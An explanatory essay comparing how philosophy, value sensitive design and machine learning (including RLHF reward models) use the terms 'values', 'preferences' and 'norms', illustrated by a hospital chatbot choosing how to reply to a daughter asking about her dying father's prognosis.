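# How philosophy, design research and machine learning use "values", "preferences" and "norms" differently

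## Why three fields use the same words for different things

"Value", "preference" and "norm" are everyday words that philosophy, design research and machine learning have made into technical terms. Philosophers use them in ethics and in the theory of rational choice. Design researchers study how technologies come to suit or fail the people who live with them, and use the words for what those people care about. Machine-learning researchers build systems that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, and use the words for both quantities inside an algorithm and the goals a finished system should serve. All three fields' uses appear in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values.

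A single sentence about AI alignment sometimes moves from values to preferences to a number. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the technical literature restates the problem of value alignment as one of encoding the preferences a person demonstrates in a reward function, which assigns numbers to outputs, and then adjusting the model so that its outputs earn the highest reward. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) found other definitions in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*. Some authors take value alignment to mean coordinating objective functions (the quantities that a person or a machine tries to maximise), while others define it around preferences over norms. Desires and intentions also appear as possible goals, according to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), and writers on alignment seldom deal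 explicitly with the difference between values and preferences.

Each field settled on meanings that suit its own work, so the differences need not be the result of carelessness.

### What each field is trying to do

Moral philosophers want to know what is good and what people ought to do. Hurka's *Value Theory* (2014) divides ethical theory into a theory of the right and a theory of value. A theory of the right sorts actions into right and wrong ones, for instance by holding that lying is wrong. A theory of value identifies which states of affairs are good or evil in themselves, and may hold that pleasure and knowledge are good and pain is evil. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) lists the traditional questions about value: which things are good, how good they are, and whether they are subjective psychological states or objective states of the world. The two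 branches connect in consequentialism, for example, which holds that a person ought to do whatever would be best and so needs an account of the good before it can determine which actions are right.

Philosophers who ask what is good allow that a person, or a whole society, may care about the wrong things. Counting how many people agree therefore does not usually settle the question, and the evidence is mostly argument from principles, counterexamples and imagined cases.

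Design researchers start from a practical problem, which is that a team about to build something does not yet know what matters to the people who will have to live with it. Value sensitive design, a method from the 1990s, is one response. Friedman, Kahn and Borning present it as a way to account for human values throughout the design process, through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations that inform one another. One of their case studies concerns web browser cookies and the value of informed consent. Another concerns large office displays that serve as a "window" on the outside world, and how they affect the well-being of the people indoors and privacy in public spaces. *Value Sensitive Design* defines a value in a way that fits this task, as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", whether lofty or mundane.

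These people are the stakeholders, who include more than users. Delft Design for Values' *What is Design for Values?* counts any individual, group or organisation whose rights, needs or interests a design may affect. *About VSD*, a page on value sensitive design's own website, separates direct from indirect stakeholders. It also separates the designers' own values from those that the technology explicitly supports and those that stakeholders hold. These distinctions can help a team avoid mistaking its own concerns for everybody's. In participatory design, a related tradition, the people whom a system will affect help to design it.

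Machine-learning engineers also need a quantity that a computer can calculate. Training a model means changing its internal numbers a little at a time, in whichever direction improves a score, so training a model to be considerate requires a numerical measure of considerateness or of some substitute for it. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the tools for this to control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, where success has a clear definition, such as using the least energy. They describe costs, rewards and models of preference as tools that different fields use to compare how good actions or states are. They also point out that the literature uses the word "value" in more than one sense. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect reward, a value is a numerical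 estimate of the reward still to come. A "human value", by contrast, often means a moral or ethical principle, and technical papers do not define the term well.

Conversation has no built-in score, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of supplying one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned models of preference. Engineers begin with a language model that can already follow a request. The model generates two answers to the same request, and an annotator picks the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this form of data as standard. The recorded choice is a rater label, and sometimes another model supplies it instead of a person. The engineers use many such labels to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single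 number, higher for the kind of answer that raters chose. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the method arose for goals that people find hard to specify, and that it largely shapes style. In one of his examples, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells the user to practise and stop overthinking, while a warmer one first acknowledges the stress. RLHF is now one of several stages of training. Where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in mathematics, engineers can reward correctness directly.

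### Descriptive and normative claims

A descriptive claim reports what people do, want or believe, while a normative claim states what is good or what someone ought to do. Many moral words have both a descriptive and a normative use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* explains that "morality" can refer either to a code of conduct that a society puts forward or an individual accepts, or to the code that all rational people would put forward under specified conditions. The two uses differ in what accepting an account of morality commits someone to. An anthropologist can describe another group's code accurately and in full without drawing any conclusion about how she should behave. Someone who accepts a normative account is committed to regarding some behaviour as immoral, perhaps including something she is tempted to do.

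"Value" divides in the same way. Normative value is what is good or worth caring about, whether or not anyone cares about it, and a held value is something a person or group does care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* similarly distinguishes what is good or bad from what people judge to be so. Philosophers disagree about whether both kinds of value exist. Ethical relativists, for example, hold that the only moralities are the codes of actual societies and individuals, and that talk of a universal one refers to nothing. The distinction also leaves open whether facts about people can support conclusions about what they ought to do.

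The fields do not divide neatly into those that describe what people care about and those that make normative claims. Value sensitive design does both. The Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design* says that values such as justice and human dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them, and that a group's belief in slavery does not make slavery acceptable.

The words "norm" and "normative" can mislead, because saying that a group has a norm is a descriptive claim, even though the norm itself tells people what they should do. "On this ward the consultant breaks bad news" can be true even if the consultant ought not to. *Evaluative vs. Deontic Concepts* further divides normative claims by separating evaluative concepts, such as "good", from deontic ones, such as "ought".

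Descriptive claims about what people care about need evidence, and researchers often get it by elicitation, which is any procedure for getting people to express what they want or care about, such as a survey, an interview, a design workshop or a request to choose between two chatbot answers. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's choices. The wording of the question matters. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, observes that English speakers ask about preferences by asking which alternative someone would choose, which they like better, or which they think would be better. Someone may like one film better, think another would be better for the children, and choose a third because the cinema is nearer. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* notes that values and preferences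 are not necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

### A question to a hospital chatbot

Suppose a hospital offers a chatbot to patients' families. A woman writes that her father has asked whether he is dying, and she wants to know how to answer. The system generates two replies. Reply A is warm and leaves out the prognosis. Reply B explains how to tell him gently. The developers show both replies to raters, and 70 per cent choose A. This ordinary case contains all the things that the three fields study under the names "values", "preferences" and "norms".

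It contains the raters' preference for A over B. The daughter has not compared the two replies, and the father, who has the most at stake, will probably see neither. Each label records that one rater put one text above another, so the labels show that 70 per cent of raters preferred A, but not how much better they thought it was or what they liked about it. The machine-learning team can still use the labels as they are to fit a reward model that scores replies like A above replies like B.

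The case also involves several held values, including honesty and compassion. The daughter, her father, the nurses and the raters may all care about both, including the raters who disagreed about the replies. Caring about honesty does not by itself rank anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference evaluates one item relative to another, on behalf of some agent, whereas calling a thing good or desirable evaluates that thing alone. Two people who value both honesty and compassion can therefore choose differently between A and B, and two people who choose A can have different concerns. A design researcher would want to learn what these concerns were, and would talk to the family, the ward staff and the paid raters. The father counts as an indirect stakeholder even if he never uses the chatbot.

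One family may expect the eldest child to tell the patient, while one hospital may leave it to the doctor and expect relatives to keep quiet until the doctor has spoken. These are norms in the sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, which are a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its various members in different situations. Expectations largely keep a social norm in place. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out, people follow such a rule because they prefer to conform, provided that others also conform and think that one should. If the daughter expects other relatives to leave the news to the doctor, and to disapprove of her if she doesn't, the norm influences her whatever she privately thinks.

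Those expectations can be wrong. The same entry reports a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, each family on a ward could privately favour telling the patient but keep silent because of what it expects of the others. Interviews about held values would then suggest that families favour telling the patient, while their observed conduct would suggest that they oppose it. Norms also differ from personal tastes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on normativity contrasts a shared standard, by which people judge an action right or wrong, with a personal preference of the moment.

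What the daughter ought to do is still an open question. It involves both of Hurka's branches, because it includes whether it would be good for her father to know and whether it would be wrong to keep the truth from him now that he has asked. Someone might argue that his question entitles him to an answer. Someone else might argue that a frightened man who asks whether he is dying may be asking for comfort, and that she should first find out which he wants. Both conclusions are normative claims, and the case as described doesn't establish either one. It includes only the raters' choice, what the people involved care about, and the custom of the family or the ward.

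### The terms side by side

The table gives one working definition of each term in each field, based on its most typical use, and the sections that follow qualify these definitions. Usage also varies within each field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists at least three ways philosophers use "value theory", and according to its entry on preferences, nobody has yet produced an account of that concept that serves every discipline that relies on it.

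| | Philosophy | Design research | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Value** | What is in fact good or worth caring about | What a person or group considers important in life | A numerical estimate of the reward still to come; in alignment papers, also the human concerns that a model should respect |
| **Preference** | An agent's evaluation of one alternative as better than another | What a stakeholder reports or shows that they want from a design | A rater's recorded choice between two outputs |
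| **Norm** | A standard that says what people ought to do or have reason to do | A social rule in the setting where people will use the system | A specification of what a model should and should not do |

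## Values in philosophy: what is good and what people hold dear

The daughter who wrote to the hospital chatbot might tell a friend that honesty is one of her values, that she values her father's trust, and that it would be valuable for him to know how ill he is. The first remark reports a held value, the second describes her own attitude, and the third is a claim about normative value. The noun "a value" also has another use. A philosopher who calls honesty a value usually means that honesty makes things better, whether or not anyone cares about it.

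### Good of its kind, good for someone, and simply good

The word "good" also has several uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value theory distinguishes "pleasure is good", which is about something there can be more or less of, from "it is good that you came", "it is good for him to talk to her" and "that is a good knife". On the ward, Reply A may be good by the usual standards for chatbot replies without being good for the father, and what is good for him may not give the best outcome overall once his family's interests count too. A rater who picks A has probably judged only which reply is better by the standards for chatbot replies.

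The things called good in sentences like "pleasure is good" are also hard to compare, according to the same entry. Asking whether pleasure is better than knowledge makes little sense until someone specifies an amount of each, and the same seems true of honesty and compassion.

Philosophers also ask why a good thing is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines intrinsic value as the value something has "in itself" or "for its own sake". All other value is extrinsic. Instrumental value is the familiar example. Money is good because of what it buys, which may itself be good only because of what it leads to. Philosophers can agree that something is good and still disagree about which kind of value it has. According to the value-theory entry, Mill had to treat knowledge as good only for its effects, whereas G. E. Moore counted it among the things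 good in themselves. Someone who wants the father to know the truth so that he can settle his affairs treats it as instrumentally valuable, while a nurse who thinks he would be better off knowing even if he could do nothing with the knowledge treats it as intrinsically valuable.

### "Good", "ought" and "cruel"

An earthquake can be bad, but nobody can say it ought not to have happened in the sense that a person ought not to lie. Evaluative and deontic claims can also conflict. Suppose someone could prevent two murders by committing one. One murder is a better outcome than two, yet most people think she still ought not to commit it. The value-theory entry treats such cases as the central problem for consequentialists, who explain what people ought to do by what would be best. Similarly, it might be better for the father to know, even if his daughter ought not to tell him because she promised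 to leave the news to the doctor.

In *The normativity of evaluative concepts*, Tappolet raises a puzzle about separating "good" from "ought". Deontic concepts, such as "ought", appear to be at the heart of normativity, so the more sharply the two are separated, the less plausible it is that "good" is a normative concept.

"Good" and "ought" convey almost nothing about what a thing is like, while "cruel", "brave" and "tactful" convey a good deal. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), called concepts of the second kind thick. Facts about the world determine whether they apply, and applying one normally gives somebody a reason to act. (The "thick models of value" in some alignment papers are a separate proposal.) R. M. Hare thought that a philosopher could divide a thick concept into a description and a verdict, so that "cruel" would mean something like "causes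 suffering, and is bad for it". John McDowell doubted this, arguing that someone who didn't see the point of calling things cruel could not work out which new cases the word covers. For example, a surgeon can cause pain without being cruel, and a person can be cruel by staying silent. If McDowell is right, no list of neutral features, such as length or the number of sympathetic phrases, will pick out all and only the tactful replies to the daughter.

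### Wanting something and valuing it

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt described an addict who hates his addiction. He wants the drug badly enough to take it every time, but he would get rid of the craving if he could. Anyone who inferred his values from his desires or his choices would conclude that he values the drug highly. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) has a less extreme case, a squash player who is losing badly and wants to hit his opponent in the face with the racquet. He doesn't think, even for a moment, that this would be good.

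Wanting something is therefore not enough for valuing it. Samuel Scheffler, in his essay *Valuing* (2010), proposes that a person who values something meets four conditions. She believes that it is good or worthwhile. She is open to a range of emotions about it, such as pleasure when it does well and distress when someone damages it. She regards those emotions as appropriate, and she treats facts about the thing as reasons when she decides what to do. The addict meets the second condition but not the third. He panics when his supply runs out, but he doesn't think he is losing anything that deserves such a response.

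Scheffler's conditions also separate valuing a thing from believing that it is valuable. A man may believe that birdwatching is worthwhile and still feel nothing when a developer drains the marsh. Joseph Raz allows for this in *Value, Respect, and Attachment* (2001). He argues that everyone has reason to respect what is valuable, which includes not destroying it, but nobody has to take up every worthwhile activity. Elizabeth Anderson adds in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993) that people value things in different ways, such as loving a child, respecting a stranger, admiring a painting or using a tool. Someone who valued a friend only as a tool would be valuing the friend in the wrong way, even if he valued the friend very highly.

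David Lewis offered a simpler theory in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), that valuing something is wanting to want it. This fits the addict, who wants not to want the drug. It fits less well with a boy whose aunt will pay him if he comes to want to play the piano. He may want that desire purely for the money, without valuing piano playing at all.

A person can meet all of Scheffler's conditions and still value something worthless. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If the man also thinks the counting worthwhile, grieves when he loses his place, and plans his week around it, then he values it. The main theories of value disagree about whether that makes it good.

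### Whether valuing makes a thing good

*Philosophy and Value* presents subjectivism and objectivism as the main positions on the nature of value. Subjectivists hold that a thing is good because people value or want it, or would do so if they had the facts and thought clearly. This would explain why value motivates people, and it requires no facts beyond those of psychology. But Rawls's man who wants to count blades of grass might still want to do so even if he were fully informed and reasoned well. Some subjectivists accept that counting grass would then be good for him, and Rawls himself allowed that it could be. It is harder to accept that other people's suffering is good for someone who values it, even if he is consistent and well informed.

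Realists about value, or objectivists, say that some things are good regardless of anyone's attitudes. On this view, someone who thinks the best life is one spent counting blades of grass is mistaken. J. L. Mackie objected in *Ethics* (1977) that such values would be unlike anything else in the universe and that people would need a special faculty to detect them. He concluded that ordinary claims about objective goodness are all false. Realists often answer that good evidence gives people reason to believe things whether or not they care about evidence, and that Mackie's own argument relies on reasons of this kind. This answer weakens the charge that objective value is strange, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes to know about it.

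The fitting-attitude account lies between these positions. To call something "desirable" is to say that people would be right to desire it, whereas "visible" means only that a thing can be seen. On this account, to be good is to merit a favourable attitude, so the grass-counter's devotion doesn't make counting good, because counting doesn't merit it. The value-theory entry describes T. M. Scanlon's related "buck-passing" theory, on which to call something valuable is to say that it has other properties that provide reasons to respond to it in certain ways. Both theories explain "good" in deontic terms, which reverses the consequentialist's order of explanation and would close the gap that worried Tappolet.

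These accounts also require the defender to specify who should have the attitude and which responses count, since a reason to dread something suggests that it is bad. The best-known objection is the wrong kind of reason problem. If a demon will kill your family unless you desire a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to desire the mud. A simple version of the account then implies that the mud is good, which it obviously isn't. The same problem could arise in a rating task, where a rater who earned a bonus for favouring long answers would have a reason to favour them even though the bonus didn't make the answers any better.

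A common reply is that only reasons that come from the object itself should count, and the demon's threat comes instead from the benefits of having the attitude. The value-theory entry reports a difficulty for this reply. If the demon threatens to harm you unless you cheat at a game, you have a reason to cheat, but cheating is still not a correct move. The same problem arises here without any attitude, so the distinction between attitudes and their objects cannot fully explain it. A defender might say that the right reasons are the ones that show the object to be good, but that would make the account circular.

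### One value or many

Monists hold that there is only one ultimate value. Pluralists hold that there are several, and that none of them reduces to another or to a "supervalue", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* calls it. Monism is simpler, but it may leave out much that people seem to care about for good reason. A monist about pleasure must either call knowledge that brings no pleasure worthless or find some hidden pleasure in it, whereas a pluralist can add knowledge to the list of values. Blum observes that monism predominated for most of the history of philosophy but now has only a few defenders.

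Pluralists have to explain how a person can choose sensibly when one option has more of one value and another has more of a different value. In the sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, values such as liberty and equality are incommensurable if they cannot both be reduced to a common measure. Ruth Chang warns in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013) that philosophers have used the word for "a jumble of loosely related ideas". One of these ideas applies to options instead of values, as in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025), which calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equal.

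Options can involve several values without being incommensurable in Wang's sense. In the value-theory entry's example, Rodin is perhaps neither a better nor a worse artist than Mozart, nor exactly as good. But Rodin is certainly a better artist than Salieri, even though Salieri and Mozart were both better composers than Rodin. Options can also be incommensurable under monism. If happiness is the only value but comes in higher and lower forms, there may be no answer to which of two mixtures contains more happiness.

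### The small-improvement argument

Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. Wang uses the case to explain a test that philosophers have long applied to such choices. Call fighting A and staying B, and let A+ be fighting with a slightly greater contribution to the war. The argument then goes as follows:

1. A is not better than B, and B is not better than A.
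2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B. The small gain doesn't settle the matter.
4. Suppose that A and B were equally good. Anything better than A would then be better than B as well.
5. By steps 2 and 4, A+ would be better than B, which contradicts step 3.
6. So A and B are not equally good, and none of the three standard relations holds between them.

No single numerical scale can represent this. Suppose a function *v* gives each option a number, so that one option is better than another exactly when its number is higher, and two options are equally good exactly when their numbers are equal. If *v*(A) and *v*(B) differ, step 1 is false. If they are equal, *v*(A+) is higher than both, and step 3 is false.

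Several scales together can represent incommensurability. Wang draws on a model by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, in which two options are incommensurable if it is permissible to prefer either one. For illustration, suppose reply A scores 8 for warmth and 3 for candour, reply B scores 4 and 7, and reply A+ scores 8 and 3.4. Each reply's total depends on how the weight is divided between warmth and candour.

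| Weight on warmth | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.24 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.16 | 5.2 |

If all three weightings are permissible, A+ is better than A, because it scores higher in every row. Neither A nor A+ is better than B, because how they rank against B depends on the row. An engineer who uses only the middle row gets a tie between A and B, and even the slightest improvement to A then ranks it above B. A reward model's single score likewise can't show that the ranking depends on the weighting.

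The small-improvement argument shows only that the three standard relations fail to hold, and the options might be impossible to compare. Chang thinks that many of them are comparable in a fourth way, called parity. *Human in the Loop!* describes options on a par as each better in some respects, very different in their qualities, and "in the same neighbourhood of value overall". Her 2002 article *The Possibility of Parity* argues for comparability by imagining a very bad painter, who is plainly a worse artist than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. It then imagines improving the painter in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. If no tiny step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Critics reply that similar reasoning would prove that removing grains one at a time never destroys a heap.

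### Ignorance or vagueness

Two rival explanations challenge the premises of the small-improvement argument rather than its logic. Wang cites Paul Forrester for the view that hard choices are hard only because people don't know the answer. On this view, fighting is better than staying, worse, or exactly as good, and the student cannot tell which. He can therefore say that he doesn't know whether A is better than B, but not that A isn't better. Wang, who calls this a minority position, replies that the student could know exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare, and still find the choice hard. This reply isn't conclusive, because the student might know every outcome but not how much each one matters.

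In an example from Chang's 2002 article, someone tastes a coffee and a tea. She judges that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would not taste better than the coffee either. Ignorance is a less plausible explanation here, because it is odd to suppose that she has missed a fact about her own taste. But people do sometimes misjudge their own experience, and the example concerns only a trivial choice.

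John Broome has argued that apparent incommensurability is vagueness. "Better", like "bald", has no sharp boundary. On one common theory of vagueness, every precise way of drawing the boundary makes option A better, option B better or the two equal, so one of these three relations always holds, though in vague cases it is indeterminate which.

Chang answers both proposals by asking when a person may flip a coin. If the options are like closed boxes, the person may pick one at random. If a concept is vague, the person may make it precise in an arbitrary way. Chang holds that when options are on a par, their relation never makes a coin flip permissible, although something external, such as a lack of time, might. Wang disagrees and sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. This example is a serious problem for Chang's test, because if coin flips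 are wrong only when a great deal is at stake, their wrongness doesn't show that the options are on a par. The table above fits all of these views equally well. Its rows could be permissible weightings, ways of making "better" precise, or guesses at a single correct weighting that nobody knows.

### Chang's two mistakes in AI design

In February 2025 Chang told an Oxford audience that AI design contains two fundamental mistakes about human values. Cheng describes both mistakes in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

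Chang calls the first "values proxy", the assumption that a designer can always achieve an evaluative goal by pursuing some non-evaluative substitute across a wide range of circumstances. For instance, a company that wants the best candidate might build a system that looks for CVs like those of its current staff, which might then mark people down for not resembling them. Chang holds that such proxies are bound to fail as circumstances vary, which is close to McDowell's point about "cruel". She recommends systems that mostly process evaluative facts directly, each limited to one kind of normative problem.

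The hiring example doesn't establish such a general claim, because it involves only one crude proxy. Most philosophers accept that two situations cannot differ in value without differing in some other respect. If they are right, some pattern of non-evaluative facts, perhaps a long and irregular one, matches "best candidate". Chang must also claim that no designer could find that pattern and that no system could learn it well enough for people to rely on it.

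The second mistake is to assume that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that ethics, law and economics all rest on this assumption. A machine built on it can choose A, choose B or declare a tie, so it cannot recognise a hard choice. In Cheng's account, Chang says that people facing such a choice either drift into an option or commit to one. Someone who commits to a life with Harry thereby makes him the best partner for her. A machine might predict her commitment, but the prediction cannot create that value, so Chang wants machines to ask for human input when a choice is hard.

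Wang agrees that designers cannot represent incommensurable options with a single reward function, and adds that listing every option that no other beats on all counts doesn't help. Preventing the Holocaust and eating cake could both be on such a list, since the cake is better as food, yet nobody finds that choice hard. But Wang objects that Chang never specifies which systems she means. A language model can generate a long explanation of why a choice is hard, although Wang doubts that it is choosing between the options. People have also relied for decades on software that could not identify hard choices, and a self-driving car that left every such choice to its driver would be dangerous.

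Wang sketches a system with several reward functions, each using a slightly different permissible weighting, as in the rows of the table. The system would rank one option above another only when all the functions did, and would treat disagreement between them as the sign of a hard choice. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one function.

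## Values in design research: what people consider important in life

Value sensitive design starts from held values. Its founding definition covers whatever people consider important in life, whether or not they are right. Design researchers have reason to care about such values even when their object is worthless. Rawls's man who counts blades of grass, for example, would lose what he cares about most if his city replaced its lawns with gravel, and a planner who had met him could at least take that into account.

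### From morning tea to "ethics and morality"

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning illustrate the definition with children, friendship, morning tea, a walk in the woods, good science and clean air. So someone who looks forward to her tea every morning has tea among her values. They also include "personal values", such as a preference for certain colours on a screen.

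However, they concentrate on values with ethical import, which concern matters such as fairness, justice, welfare and virtue. They list thirteen that designers often encounter: privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability, informed consent, human welfare, property, freedom from bias, usability for everyone, courtesy, calmness, identity and environmental sustainability. They give each a working definition. Autonomy, for instance, is people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways that they believe will help them achieve their goals. They warn that some of the values overlap and that the list is incomplete, and they name nineteen further candidates, including compassion, warmth and kindness. A team building the hospital chatbot would not find honesty on either list. The closest entry is informed consent, which requires accurate disclosure.

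The June 2003 draft of *Value Sensitive Design* listed twelve values, leaving out courtesy, and gave them "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process". The version published in 2006 makes a weaker claim, calling the list a heuristic for suggesting values to consider. A team following the 2003 wording would have to favour privacy when dividing up its time and money, but a team using the 2006 list could consider privacy, find that it wasn't at stake, and move on.

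By 2019 the definition itself included the emphasis on ethics. Batya Friedman and David Hendry's book of that year, as quoted in *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024), defines values as whatever is important in people's lives, "with a focus on ethics and morality". It is unclear whether morning tea counts as a value under this definition. It does if "a focus" only means that designers should look at moral matters first, but if the phrase limits what a value is, tea counts only if it has some moral significance, as it might for a patient who has few other decisions left to make.

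Van de Poel accepts the 2019 definition as a broad characterisation. But he points out that some people find it important to treat others differently because of their race, gender or age, and that this doesn't make discrimination morally valuable. The added phrase may not exclude these convictions. If "ethics and morality" names a subject, a racist's opinion about how to treat other races belongs to it. If it means what is morally right, the definition does exclude the racist's conviction, but then an interview alone could not establish that something is a value. The table compares both wordings with normative value.

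| | 2006 wording | 2019 wording | Normative value |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Morning tea, for someone who looks forward to it** | Included | Doubtful | Perhaps, as a small pleasure |
| **Privacy, for someone who cares about it** | Included | Included | Included on most views |
| **Racial discrimination, for someone who thinks it important** | Included | Included if "ethics and morality" names a subject | Excluded |
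| **A good that nobody has noticed yet** | Excluded | Excluded | Included if realists are right |

### Three kinds of investigation

Friedman and colleagues used all three of the method's kinds of investigation, conceptual, technical and empirical, in their project on web browser cookies.

The team began with a conceptual investigation of who is affected, which values are at stake and what those values mean. It drew on the ethics of research with human subjects to break informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. It then used these criteria in a technical investigation, which examines the technology itself, to assess how two popular browsers had handled cookies between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default and did not explain the likely harms and benefits of accepting one. The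 team therefore redesigned the Mozilla browser to show each new cookie in a sidebar, where users could click on it to learn more or manage it.

Empirical investigations study the people who use a technology or live with its effects. When the team evaluated its redesign, it realised that constant requests for consent could lead people to accept or decline automatically. In response, it added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its account of informed consent and changed its software.

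The people to study include direct stakeholders, who interact with a system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, whom the system affects in other ways. In the project on office displays, a camera filmed a public plaza and a screen showed the view to people working indoors. The researchers measured the office workers' heart rates and tested their creativity. They also surveyed 750 people walking through the plaza and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about privacy, whether the images went to a nearby office or to Tokyo. A study of the office workers alone would have covered the display's benefits but missed the privacy concerns of the people being filmed.

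### The father as an indirect stakeholder

Friedman and colleagues use patients as an example of indirect stakeholders whom designers tend to neglect. Computerised medical record systems have often suited the insurers, hospitals, doctors and nurses who use them, with too little regard for patients' privacy. The father in the hospital case is in a similar position, since the chatbot's reply may determine what he learns about his own death. No rater represents him, because the raters had to compare two texts, not find out what he wants.

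A design team would list the possible benefits and harms for him, then identify the values these involve. He might hear the truth in a way that frightens him, which concerns his welfare. He might die without making arrangements he would have wanted to make, which concerns his autonomy. His daughter has also typed details of his illness into a computer system, possibly without asking him, which concerns his privacy. The raters could not express a view on this by choosing between replies A and B, because she typed the details before either reply existed.

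The team would next have to decide what it means by privacy. Van de Poel describes three conceptions, using the example of a health app. If privacy is secrecy, the hospital should store as little as possible and delete it soon. If privacy is control, the father should be able to decide who sees the information. If privacy means that information should go only where people would find it appropriate, the system might pass the daughter's question to a ward nurse but never to an employer. The team must then turn its chosen conception into software requirements. Van de Poel does this through a hierarchy of values, norms and requirements.

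Interviews can test whether the team has understood the father's concerns. If he is too ill to take part, an advocate could speak for him. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking "Why?" more than once. In their example, an older person objects to a video system that lets her family see her home. Asked why, she says she doesn't mind them knowing she has visitors but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. Asked why again, she says she might have a new friend, which is none of their business. Similarly, the father might say he wants the truth, and then explain that he wants to see his brother in time.

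Compassion and honesty seem to conflict in the choice between A and B, partly because of how the system wrote the two replies. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to treat a conflict between values as a constraint on the design, and not usually as a choice of one value over another. One way to do this is to look for another adequate interpretation of a value, which van de Poel calls respecification. If honesty requires never misleading a patient who asks, but doesn't require telling him everything at once, the system could write a third reply, suggesting that the daughter ask her father how much he wants to know and offering to have a nurse join them.

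Stakeholders may still disagree about such a feature. Van de Poel describes a method that separates "value flows", features that most or all stakeholders want, from "value dams", features that some strongly oppose. Designers usually include the flows and avoid the dams. Under this method, a 70 per cent majority for reply A would not justify it if patients strongly objected to chatbots that avoided the subject of dying.

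Critics object that value sensitive design derives ethics from stakeholders' opinions. Van de Poel, however, wants designers and stakeholders to deliberate about whether there are good reasons to pursue the values stakeholders express.

### Starting from a list or from people's lives

In *Values as lived experience* (2009), Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche objected to the method's classifications of values, its inadequate guidance on empirical tools, and the order of its steps. They feared a list would bias researchers towards the values on it. They wanted researchers to first discover the values people live by in a particular setting, and only then use lists, as a tool for analysis.

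The order could matter on the ward. A team that began with the thirteen values might interpret a family's silence about the prognosis as a failure of informed consent. A team that first spent time with the family might learn that the relatives take turns at the bedside and that each dreads being there when the patient finds out. The second team would have a reason to help the relatives discuss the prognosis with him together.

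In *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop*, Friedman, Harbers and colleagues (2021) reply that the list's creators offered it as examples of commonly held values, never as a canonical or universal set. This fairly describes the 2006 list but is less convincing as a defence of the 2003 version, because giving twelve values a distinctive claim on resources raises them above other values even if the list is incomplete.

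Lists can also help researchers notice values that participants don't mention. The father's relatives may never bring up his privacy, since they are the ones sharing his information, and researchers who relied on the family's account could easily overlook it. A team that checked its findings against the list would probably notice the omission, even if it checked the list last, as Le Dantec and her colleagues recommend.

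The complaint about empirical tools is somewhat weaker now. Van de Poel counts seventeen methods in Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book, some of which don't require researchers to define a value in advance. *About VSD* mentions a project on how mobile phones could help keep homeless young people safe. In a 2011 study for that project, Woelfer and colleagues deliberately left "safety" undefined. They gave participants two identical maps of the area, one for daytime and one for night, and asked them to mark in red and green how safe they felt in different places. Participants also wrote stories about a phone keeping a homeless young person safe. The researchers found that safety depended heavily on time and place, and that a phone could create danger as well as reduce it. For example, someone who needed to charge a phone might trespass to use a secluded power outlet, a risk that a designer's own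 definition of safety could easily have left out.

It is harder to establish that these methods lead to better technology. According to Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, early projects counted as successes because they showed that designers could address values at all. They call for a collection of case studies that includes failures. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from a weak method or an unskilled designer.

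### Universal values and the researcher's voice

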